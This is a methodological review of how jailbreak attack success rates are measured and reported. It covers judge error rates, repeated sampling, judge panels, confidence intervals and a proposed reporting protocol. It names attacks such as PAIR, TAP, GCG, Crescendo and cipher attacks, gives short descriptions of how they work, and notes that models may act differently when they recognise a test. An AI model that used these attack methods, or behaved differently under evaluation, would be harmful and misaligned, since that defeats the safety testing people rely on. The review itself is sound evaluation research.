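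The correction divides by s − f, so when this difference is small, it magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, using shared error rates produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. The same problem arises when jailbreak tests compare attacks. Nguyen and colleagues' preference classifier counted none of the 150 DeepInception cases as successes, while their Qwen3 judge counted 56. At least one of these judges probably has very different error rates on fictional stories than on direct answers.

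### What validation studies have found

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, uses three automated scores to rank commercial models by how well they resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checks these scores against human labels for 600 responses. The combined scores wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless responses and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. They wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses to requests about chemical weapons and less than 3% in every other area. The share of harmful responses they missed ranged from 11.4% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology.

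These errors should make most individual ASRs too low for jailbreaks that often work. They probably also reduce the number of "universal" jailbreaks in the ranking, since a jailbreak must succeed on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area to qualify. The true error rates may be somewhat higher, because the reviewers re-examined only the cases where people and the automated scores disagreed, so their review could only remove disagreements.

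Three other studies found quite different patterns. *FinSafetyBench* (2026) tested a judge on financial crime, *SARSteer* (2025) tested one on models that take audio input, and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) tested one on requests that varied in language and tense. The last column of the table shows how often each judge would report at least one success among ten harmless responses if its errors were independent.

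| Study | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | False any-of-10 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 2.3% | 23.6% | 21% |
| *FinSafetyBench* | 4.2% | 8.5% | 35% |
| *SARSteer* | 13.7% | 1.6% | 77% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% | 76% |

Some of these rates differ from the published ones because researchers calculate error rates in different ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* calculates its false-positive rate of 3.7% by dividing 10 false positives by all 270 labelled responses. The study's other figures imply that only about 75 of the 270 were harmless, so the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless responses. A tester who put 3.7% into the correction formula would subtract far too little.

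How researchers choose which responses to label also matters. *FinSafetyBench* sampled about 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses for each jailbreak method. The published rates imply that 96% of the flagged responses and about 9% of the unflagged ones were real jailbreaks. If the judge had flagged only 5% of the responses in the full benchmark, the true rate would be 5% × 0.96 + 95% × 0.09, or about 13%, but the correction formula with the study's f and s would give 0.9%. The formula fails because flagged responses make up a much larger share of the balanced sample than of the benchmark, which raises both f and s. A tester with a balanced sample should instead weight the two groups by their shares of the full benchmark, as in the first calculation. Timm and colleagues balanced part of their sample in the same way.

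Overall agreement with people is a poor basis for choosing a judge for repeated sampling. In *MultiBreak* (2026), Llama Guard agreed with human labels more often than a GPT judge but also flagged many more harmless responses. The GPT judge might therefore be the better choice for an any-of-100 test.

### Judging the responses that another judge has flagged

Schwinn and colleagues conducted the largest of these validation studies, with 6,642 human labels. They ran five attacks on four open models using 100 HarmBench requests, and people labeled only the responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged. They then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be 50% accurate. The judges' average accuracy was below 60%. HarmBench's classifier, which did well in the tests in the previous section, correctly classified only 45% of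 Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests.

They conclude that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip in adversarial tests. This is true of the responses they labelled, but their selection removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which are the easiest to judge. Accuracy would be much higher across all of a model's responses. However, an any-of-n test depends heavily on the difficult cases, because a single one can decide whether a request counts as a success.

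The study also doesn't make clear how often the StrongREJECT judge was right. It describes 1,437 of the flagged responses as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. The paper notes fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which suggests that only 22% of the flagged responses were harmful.

That share is the judge's *precision*, which depends on both the judge and how common harmful responses are. With f = 3% and s = 90%, precision is 41% if 2.3% of responses are harmful and 97% if half are. The judge's precision will tend to be low for attacks that produce thousands of mostly harmless responses.

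When Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR on Gemma 3 1B by the judge's precision, the random-alteration attack of Hughes and colleagues fell from first place to last. This suggests much of its apparent advantage came from false positives. Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged responses by hand in their own study, so this finding doesn't undermine their original results.

Beyer and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their repeated-sampling experiments. Two people labelled 400 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged. The judge's precision was 59% for greedy responses and 54% for responses that were the only one flagged among many samples, where false positives are most likely. Correcting for false positives lowered GCG's any-of-50 rate on Gemma 3 1B only from 73% to 70%, because most successful requests had several flagged responses, at least one of which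 was probably harmful.

This correction appears to assume that the judge's mistakes on different responses to a request are independent. If the judge instead made the same mistake on every flagged response to a request, the 73% would fall to about 39%. That is still well above the single-response rate of 25%, which becomes 15% after multiplying by the 59% precision. (The paper's corrected single-response rate is 20%, which doesn't match the method it describes.) Repeated sampling therefore found more real jailbreaks, but how many more is uncertain.

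### What judges mistake for harm

Harmless responses can resemble harmful ones in several ways. *GuidedBench* (2025) includes categories for responses that agree to help and then refuse, that only reword the question, or that misunderstand what the user wanted. In *SARSteer*, the judge flagged responses for their topic even though people recognised the content as safe.

Broken text is a particular problem for repeated sampling. In *RASET* (2026), three people labelled 150 responses from models whose safety behaviour the researchers had disrupted. Llama Guard 4 and the judge from JailbreakBench had more false positives than stricter judges, largely because they counted glitchy or useless text as successful attacks. Also requiring coherent paragraphs and a quality score of at least 4 out of 5 gave the best match with the human labels. Requiring a score of 5 eliminated the false positives but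 missed harmful responses that lacked some detail.

Incoherent text becomes more common at high temperatures, so a judge's false-positive rate may depend on the decoding settings. A tester who validates a judge on greedy responses could underestimate f for responses sampled at temperature 1 and wrongly conclude that sampling had revealed more harm.

A response can also be fluent and on topic but of little use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this problem in an exercise that invited people to attack a protected model. Many participants replaced dangerous terms in their questions with vaguer ones. The resulting answers contained enough of the expected keywords to score well on a grading rubric, but many lacked the details and context that someone would need to act on them.

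The StrongREJECT instructions may also contribute to false positives because they tell the judge to choose the higher score when it is unsure how specific or convincing a response is. But they tell it to treat a response with no relevant content as a refusal, so a judge that follows them should reject most incoherent text.

#### Length and tone

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether small models' ratings change when an answer gets longer or changes tone but gives the same information. Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B rated the general quality of answers from 1 to 10:

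| Change to the answer | Llama 2 | Vicuna | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, with no new information | +0.18 | +0.21 | −0.28 |
| Fearful tone | −0.44 | −0.86 | −1.95 |
| Errors in reasoning | −1.12 | −2.00 | −4.53 |

The last row shows that the models did penalise worse answers. The first two suggest that length had a small effect and tone a larger one, especially for Qwen3. The models rated quality, not harmfulness, so these results don't show how often a safety judge would change its verdict. Schwinn and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found in 2025 that adding an apology to the start of a response could shift safety judges' preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises before complying might therefore look safer than one that gives the same content without one.

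### Ten verdicts on the same response

A judge that runs at a temperature above 0 can also disagree with itself, as Larsen's did. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis and colleagues measured this with four attacks (the random-alteration attack of Hughes and colleagues, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The judges were two versions of the moderation model Llama Guard 3. An attack counted as successful on a request only if the judge gave a verdict of "harmful" on all k readings, with k set to 1, 5 or 10.

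With the judge at temperature 0.5, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For example, PAIR's ASR fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature 0, the ASR was the same at every k. The decline must therefore come from randomness in the judge, so it doesn't show whether a jailbreak prompt would work ten times in a row.

The paper describes the effect of the judge's temperature in two opposite ways. Its introduction says that raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increases the ASR with one reading by up to 54 points, while its results section says that the ASR falls by 15 to 54 points. Both directions are possible, depending on k. Suppose a judge at temperature 0 always gives the verdict that it considers more likely:

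| Chance of a harmful verdict at temperature 1 | Temperature 0, any k | Temperature 1, k = 1 | Temperature 1, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 0.01% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 35% |

With one reading, raising the temperature adds successes among responses like those in the first row and removes them among responses like those in the second. With ten readings, raising it removes successes in almost all cases.

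The 54-point figure seems to belong to k = 10, where Crescendo's ASR fell from 86% to 32%. A judge that repeated its harmful verdicts about 91% of the time would produce a fall of that size at k = 10, but would lower the ASR only to about 78% with one reading. The introduction therefore appears to give the right number with the wrong k and the wrong direction.

The test also appears to have been very small. The main text refers to 10 requests, while an appendix bases its confidence intervals on 1,000 requests with five runs each. The smaller figure is more likely, because the requests came from JailbreakBench, which contains only 100 harmful ones, and nearly all the reported results are even percentages, as we would expect from 10 requests and five runs. If the test did use only 10 requests, the true uncertainty is much larger than the appendix implies. For one attack and judge, the ASR at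 k = 10 varied by 50 points between runs.

Monteuuis and colleagues say that a single reading overstates attack success by 12 to 24 points. This assumes the ten-reading result is correct, but they had no human labels to confirm it. If a judge flags a harmful response 90% of the time, requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row would miss that response 65% of the time. A nonsensical response that the judge always flags would still count as a successful attack. Requiring unanimity reduces random false positives, but it misses many more harmful responses and doesn't correct consistent mistakes.

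They also varied how strictly each attack chose its prompts. When a prompt had to produce ten flagged responses in a row before the attack accepted it, instead of one, the final ASR at k = 10 rose by 12 to 30 points. The stricter rule probably selects more reliable jailbreaks, but it could also select prompts whose harmless responses the judge consistently flags.

Running the judge at temperature 0 is a simpler way to reduce randomness, but some may remain if the judge runs on a company's servers. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models ten times each at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A judge that gives only one-word verdicts would probably vary less.

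### Panels of judges

Requiring several judges to agree also reduces false positives. If two judges each wrongly flag 1% of harmless responses and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01% of them. The chance of wrongly counting at least one of 100 harmless responses as a jailbreak then falls from 63% to 1%.

Different judges often make the same mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a response, the fourth judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. Adding similar judges to a panel may therefore make its verdicts look more reliable without making them much more accurate.

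*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fast scorer during each attack and then a panel of five language models, at least four of which had to classify a response as harmful for it to count as a success. The panel confirmed between 15.5% (PAIR on Claude Opus 4.8) and 93.8% (TAP on Claude Fable 5.1) of the fast scorer's successes. Comparing attacks by the fast scorer alone would have greatly favoured PAIR.

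One panel member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labeled only 20% of responses harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four. A harmful verdict under the four-of-five rule therefore usually required all four of the others to agree. Without human labels, we can't tell whether Gemini labeled too few responses harmful or the others labeled too many.

This two-stage method can also understate harm. The fast scorer decides when an attack stops, so a false positive can end the search before it reaches a real jailbreak. If the panel then rejects the flagged response, the request counts as a failure even though more attempts might have succeeded. To avoid this, the attack could continue after each rejected response until the panel confirms a success or the attempts run out.

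## What a safety benchmark should report

Readers usually can't correct a published ASR for the errors described so far because they don't know how many responses the tester collected, what settings were used, how many responses the output limit cut off, or how often the judge was wrong. Several research groups have proposed lists of what testers should publish. The lists agree on most items but conflict over temperature and how many responses to collect.

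### Published recommendations

In their position paper, Beyer and colleagues want testers to sample several responses to each prompt under realistic settings and judge each one separately. One reason is that users receive sampled responses. Another is that testers can reduce random error by drawing more samples, whereas repeating greedy decoding mostly returns the same text and can't show how typical that text is.

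They also want papers to state whether a test is "single-trial" or "many-trial". In a single-trial test, researchers finalize the prompt and then try it once. In a many-trial test, they keep collecting responses until one succeeds or the budget runs out. Thousands of attempts may cost an attacker little, but a provider can notice a stream of nearly identical prompts more easily than a single carefully built one. Every extra response also gives the judge another chance to err, so many-trial studies should account for the judge's false-positive rate and have people check the flagged responses.

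Beyer and colleagues prefer to let the model finish its response, as it normally would in a chat. A tester still needs some length limit, since a model can get stuck repeating itself. The sensible compromise is to set the limit high and report how many responses reach it.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, HarmBench's classifier and a StrongREJECT judge, on about 5.3 million responses. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They therefore recommend reporting results from more than one judge and checking about 100 responses by hand for every new attack or defence.

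A hundred checks would expose a judge that fails badly, but they can't establish the very low false-positive rate that repeated sampling requires.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and list a "minimum record" that would let another researcher repeat a test. It includes:

- the requests and how the tester chose them
- the versions of the model and tokenizer, the system prompt, the decoding settings and the seeds
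- every prompt and response in order, including failed calls and retries
- the rule for stopping an attack
- the judge's version, instructions and raw scores

A benchmark should report even small details because they can change the attack success rate substantially. When Beyer and colleagues ran the GCG attack on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 85% of requests with one standard chat template and 77% with another. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision reduced the 77% to 71%, and removing the system prompt reduced it to 47%.

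The tester also has to record how they averaged the results. Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of 90 hacking requests and 50% of 10 weapons requests. The attack success rate is 14% if each request counts equally and 30% if each category counts equally.

#### Why the baseline needs the same number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues ask testers to also send the model the unmodified requests, both once each and as many times as the attack was allowed. In their tests on Vicuna 7B, their StrongREJECT-style judge counted 24% of plain requests as successful with one response each. DeepInception, also with one response, reached 32%, only four more of the 50 requests. The translation attack did worse than the plain requests, reaching 6% even though it kept the best of four responses.

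PAIR reached 34% on the same model, with the judge choosing among three final responses. By the any-of-n bounds given earlier, three responses to each plain request would have succeeded on between 24% and 56% of requests. Without measuring that rate, we can't tell whether PAIR's prompts helped or the gain came entirely from the extra attempts.

### Best, average and combined results

Most attacks come in many versions, and papers tend to publish the version that worked best. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) compares the best version with the average one:

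$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if all versions work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests on which at least one version succeeds:

$$\mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v \in V} S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

Here V is the set of versions tested, S(v) is the set of requests on which version v succeeds, and P is the full set of requests.

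Maple and colleagues tested nine versions of PAIR on Mistral 7B, using 100 HarmBench requests. PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt, and the versions differed in the instructions given to the second model and in the number of rounds.

| Instructions | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
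| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best version succeeded on 69% of requests and the average one on 39.7%, so the VSM is (69 − 39.7) / 69, or 0.425. The UC is 88%, so other versions succeeded on 19 requests that the best one missed.

The VSM depends on which versions the tester includes. In a second experiment, Maple and colleagues tested 36 versions of an attack that teaches the model a cipher and then sends the request in code. On Mistral 7B, the best version reached 81% and the average was 15.9%, for a VSM of 0.80. Keeping only the six versions in the most successful group raises the average to 65.7% and lowers the VSM to 0.19.

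In those six versions the cipher left all 26 letters unchanged, so the request was effectively in plain text. A baseline of unmodified requests would show how often Mistral complies without the cipher.

Union Coverage is an any-of-n rate computed over versions instead of responses, so it also rises with extra attempts and with the judge's false positives. In the PAIR experiment, running the best version three times might have produced a rate anywhere from 69% to 97%. The 88% therefore doesn't show that different instructions expose different requests. To test that, a researcher could compare three versions run once each with one version run three times.

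The measures could also describe variation across decoding settings, provided the tester includes only settings that users can select.

### Where the recommendations conflict

#### Whether to report the temperature

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that testers don't need to report the target model's temperature. Their minimum list covers the judge's temperature, how many times the judge reads each response, and how many consecutive successes a prompt needed during the attack. The shifts of up to 18 points mentioned earlier had no consistent direction and didn't change the ranking of the attacks.

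An 18-point shift is weak support for leaving temperature out of a report. It is within the 12 to 24 points that the paper attributes to repeated judging, which it insists on reporting. The temperature test probably used only ten requests, so it could easily have missed a consistent effect. The paper also says earlier that unreported temperatures make studies incomparable, and later calls reporting them good practice. Testers should report the temperature, since doing so takes one line.

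#### How many responses to take

Larsen recommends collecting one response per request under greedy decoding, three at temperature 0.3 and five at higher temperatures. The majority label from three responses matched the majority label from all five 97.4% of the time at temperature 0.3, 96.0% at 0.7 and 94.8% at 1.0. Because the experiment used five responses as the reference, it can't show that five are enough.

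Nguyen and colleagues would prefer a plot of the any-of-n rate against the number of attempts. This curve is more informative about persistent users than a majority label, which hides the occasional harmful response that such users are trying to get.

In Larsen's data, 454 combinations of model and request produced at least one fully compliant response in 20. Among these, the median expected number of attempts to get one was two. The median excludes combinations that produced none, so it describes only the cases where refusals were weakest.

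#### What greedy decoding is still good for

Nguyen and colleagues accept greedy decoding as a control but not as the only test. It is worth keeping because it takes one response per request, gives nearly repeatable results, and allows comparison with years of published ASRs. It can also catch mistakes. If the greedy responses change after a software update that shouldn't have affected the model, the tester may have accidentally altered the chat template or system prompt. Testers can't use this control on commercial models that reject a temperature of 0.

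#### Arguments against stricter standards

Beyer and colleagues also give two arguments against their own position. Larger tests cost more, which could shut out researchers with small budgets, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. The second argument holds for large effects, but if two attacks score 60% and 50% on separate sets of 50 requests, the margin of error on that 10-point difference is about 19 points either way.

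They also concede that harmfulness may be too ambiguous for any judge to get every case right. This seems a good reason to publish a judge's error rates, since readers can't assume those rates are negligible.

Machine learning has advanced despite flawed measurements. Image generators, for example, improved quickly although researchers criticised the scores used to compare them. A flawed score may still rank methods correctly, which is often enough for research. A correct ranking is less adequate for a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, because that decision depends on the size of the risk.

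The hardest objection to answer is that a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. More samples and better judges would not solve this. Beyer and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to study models' internal workings instead.

### How developers report jailbreak tests

Companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two kinds of jailbreak test, both run without the additional safeguards OpenAI uses in its products.

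One test measures the share of a fixed set of adversarial prompts that Astra refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so comparisons with those models favour Astra, as OpenAI acknowledges. Half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to generate Astra's training data, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

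The other test uses attackers that adapt over several turns. For each budget of n attempts, the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Its success rate is 100% minus the any-of-n rate, so the card already contains the kind of curve that Nguyen and colleagues request. The description of the two tests gives no temperature or output limit.

OpenAI summarises Astra's resistance with one number, a 91.5% refusal rate in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If we treat the other 8.5% as a per-response failure rate, the share of requests that fail at least once in 10 responses could be anywhere from 8.5%, if the same requests fail every time, to 59%, if every request is equally likely to fail.

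Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often the model gave harmless responses to harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The rate was 94.67% (± 0.73%) through the API with no system prompt, and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with a near-final version of the Claude website's system prompt. The share of harmful responses was about 11 times as high without the system prompt, which shows how much an ASR can depend on a setting that many papers barely mention.

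Anthropic found that the model sometimes refused the explicit request but then gave related operational detail. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the flagged responses discouraged the harmful activity. Anthropic says the model always reasons before answering, but does not report an output limit or the number of responses per prompt for this test. It refers readers to an earlier system card for most of the method.

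The card gives more detail about attempts in its cybersecurity tests. An automated attacker could make up to 400 calls to the model per task, and Anthropic ran the test eight times per model. One outside team sent over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours, and another sent over 6,700. These totals help readers judge how hard the testers tried, but the simple 3/n bound on a harmful-response rate doesn't apply, because the testers worked on different tasks and could change their prompts in response to earlier answers.

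Both companies report uncertainty and repeated attempts in at least some tests. The main gaps in their reporting are decoding settings, output limits and the number of responses used to calculate each percentage.

### A reporting protocol

The protocol in the next table combines the recommendations above and is not a published standard. The last column gives the source of each item.

| What to report | Why it matters | Origin |
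|---|---|---|
| The quantity the test estimates | One-time users, persistent users and reliable prompts need different rates | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Decoding settings, system prompt and any reasoning setting | Each can change the ASR | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Per-response rate under the product's settings | It estimates what a user who asks once will get | Beyer and colleagues |
| Any-of-n curve | It shows how risk grows with persistence | Nguyen and colleagues |
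| Share of truncated responses | Their outcome may be unknown | Synthesis |
| Results at two output limits | They show whether the limit affects the ASR | Synthesis |
| Judge error rates for each attack | Readers can correct the results | Beyer and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues |
| Unmodified requests with the same number of responses | They separate better prompts from more attempts | Nguyen and colleagues |
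| One greedy response per request, where possible | It is a cheap control | Nguyen and colleagues |

Larsen is a good example of how to record settings. The paper lists the software versions, GPU, batch size, seeds, output limit and the temperature of each judge.

A tester can estimate the whole any-of-n curve from one set of responses. If s of a request's m responses are harmful, the chance that a random selection of n of them includes at least one harmful response is

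$$1 - \binom{m-s}{n}\bigg/\binom{m}{n}$$

If one of 50 responses to a request is harmful, a random ten will include it 20% of the time. Averaging this probability over requests gives the any-of-n rate (the chance that at least one of n responses is harmful) for every n up to m, the number of responses sampled per request. For larger n, the tester needs a statistical model, such as the Beta method of Feng and colleagues, and should label those results as predictions.

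The second output limit requires no new responses either. When a model generates text token by token, the limit normally doesn't affect the tokens that come before it, so the first 2,048 tokens of a longer saved response are the same as a response generated with a limit of 2,048. A good choice is one limit that nearly all responses finish within, and another half as long. If the ASR is the same at both, a higher limit probably wouldn't change it much. The tester can also cut the same responses at 512 tokens to compare them with older HarmBench results.

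To measure the judge's errors, human annotators should label a random sample of all responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. For the any-of-n rate, they should also read the flagged responses to each request the judge counted as a success until they find one that is actually harmful. This removes false successes without assuming the judge's errors are independent, but it can't recover jailbreaks the judge missed.

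### Confidence intervals that respect repeated responses

A tester who samples 50 responses to each of 200 requests gets 10,000 responses, but the 50 responses to any one request tend to have similar outcomes. They therefore provide less information about other requests than responses to 50 different requests would.

If there are N requests with m responses each, and pᵢ is the probability of a harmful response to request i, the variance of the estimated per-response rate is

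$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{m}\right]$$

The bar denotes an average over requests. Collecting more responses per request shrinks only the second term. The first term comes from differences between requests, so reducing its effect requires more requests.

Suppose that in a benchmark of 200 requests, 100 never produce a harmful response, 50 produce one 2% of the time, 30 produce one 20% of the time and 20 produce one 80% of the time. The per-response rate of harmful output is 11.5%.

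| How the tester collects responses | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 requests, 1 response each | ± 4.4 points |
| 200 requests, 50 responses each | ± 3.3 points |
| 10,000 similar requests, 1 response each | ± 0.6 points |

The extra 9,800 responses in the second row barely improve the estimate of the average, but they let a tester measure the any-of-n curve, which can't be measured from single responses. All 10,000 responses together contain about as much information as 350 independent ones, so a tester who treated them as independent would report a margin of 0.6 points instead of 3.3.

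A simple way to get the right interval is to resample requests, which is called a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all 50 responses to each one. It calculates the ASR for this new set and repeats the process thousands of times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. To compare an attack with the baseline, the program should draw the same requests for both and record the difference in ASR each time.

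This interval describes how the result might change with another set of similar requests. For conclusions about these 200 requests only, the second term of the formula is enough, and it gives a margin of 0.4 points. Papers that draw general conclusions about a model's safety need the wider interval.

Monteuuis and colleagues treat every attack run on every request as independent when they calculate their intervals. They assume 1,000 requests with five runs each, which would put an ASR of 80% between 79% and 81%. If the test used ten requests, as its results suggest, the same formula gives 67% to 89%. If the five runs on each request always agreed, there would effectively be only ten observations, and the interval would be 49% to 94%.

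Larger benchmarks are feasible, at least for outside testers with enough computing power. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with 7,826 harmful requests. With that many requests, the margin of error from the choice of requests is at most about 1.1 percentage points for a simple success rate.

If none of 200 requests succeeds, every resampled set also has an ASR of zero and the interval has no width. The tester should then report the upper bound of about 3/200, or 1.5%. Resampling also doesn't account for judge errors or luck in the attack's search for a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues recommend repeating the complete procedure to measure the effect of this luck, and Monteuuis and colleagues suggest averaging over at least three runs.

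### A sample report

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester applies an attack to the 200 requests above, with one fixed prompt per request. The model generates 50 responses to each attack prompt and 50 to each unmodified request, at the product's default temperature of 1 and with an output limit of 4,096 tokens. Brackets show approximate 95% intervals.

| Invented results | Attack | Unmodified requests |
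|---|---|---|
| Greedy control | 10% (6–14%) | 0% (up to 1.5%) |
| Per-response rate | 11.5% (8.2–14.8%) | 0.65% (0.3–1.0%) |
| Any-of-10 rate | 28% (22–34%) | 4.7% (2.5–6.9%) |
| Any-of-50 rate | 41% (34–48%) | 11% (7–15%) |
| Any-of-50 rate after people check the flagged responses | 37.5% (31–44%) | 4.5% (2–7%) |
| Responses truncated at 4,096 tokens | 0.6% | 0% |
| Per-response rate at 2,048 tokens | 11.3% | 0.65% |
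| Judge's false-positive rate | 0.4% (4 of 1,000) | 0.4% (4 of 1,000) |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% (126 of 140) | Too few harmful responses |
| Per-response rate corrected for judge errors | 12.4% | 0.3% |

The greedy control happens to be close to the per-response rate, but it doesn't show that a persistent user could succeed on more than a third of the requests. The attack's checked any-of-50 rate is 33 points above the baseline's, so the attack clearly works better than repeating the request.

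The output length limit hardly matters in this test. Halving it lowers the attack's success rate by 0.2 percentage points, and the rate would rise by at most 0.6 points even if every truncated response were harmful.

Judge errors matter much more for the unmodified requests than for the attack. The judge flagged 65 of the 10,000 baseline responses, but about 40 were probably harmless. Checking the flagged responses therefore cuts the baseline's any-of-50 rate by more than half but lowers the attack's by only 3.5 percentage points.

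The baseline also helps check the judge. As long as the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, its false-positive rate can't exceed the share of all responses it flags. In this test, the false-positive rate on baseline responses is therefore at most about 0.65%, apart from sampling error, and the tester can establish this without labelling any responses. The false-positive rate on the attack's responses could still be higher.

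#### What the test would cost

Suppose the attack's responses average 600 tokens and the baseline's, which are mostly short refusals, average 120. Including the greedy control, each condition has 10,200 responses, so the model generates about 7.3 million tokens. If the judge's instructions and the request add 500 tokens per response, the judge reads about 18 million tokens. At assumed prices of $10 per million tokens generated and $2 per million read, the total cost is about $110.

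For attacks like PAIR and GCG, proper sampling takes less computation than finding the prompt. Fifty responses of 600 tokens take 30,000 forward passes, because each pass, one run of the model's calculation, produces one token during generation. Beyer and colleagues estimate that PAIR may need 60,000 forward passes per request. GCG needs 256,000 with its usual settings, and each of those processes a whole prompt.

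If a reasoning model wrote an average of 3,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the test would generate about 69 million tokens instead of 7.3 million. A tester who can't generate that many should cut the number of responses per request before cutting the number of requests, and report an any-of-n curve that stops at a smaller n.

Human labelling is likely to be the larger part of the work. Labelling the roughly 2,100 responses that the sample report relies on would take about 36 hours at one minute each, plus time to check the flagged successes. A tester with less time could label fewer responses and publish the wider range for the judge's error rates. Even with 1,000 harmless responses, 4 of them false positives, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 1.0%, so the corrected baseline rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.6%.
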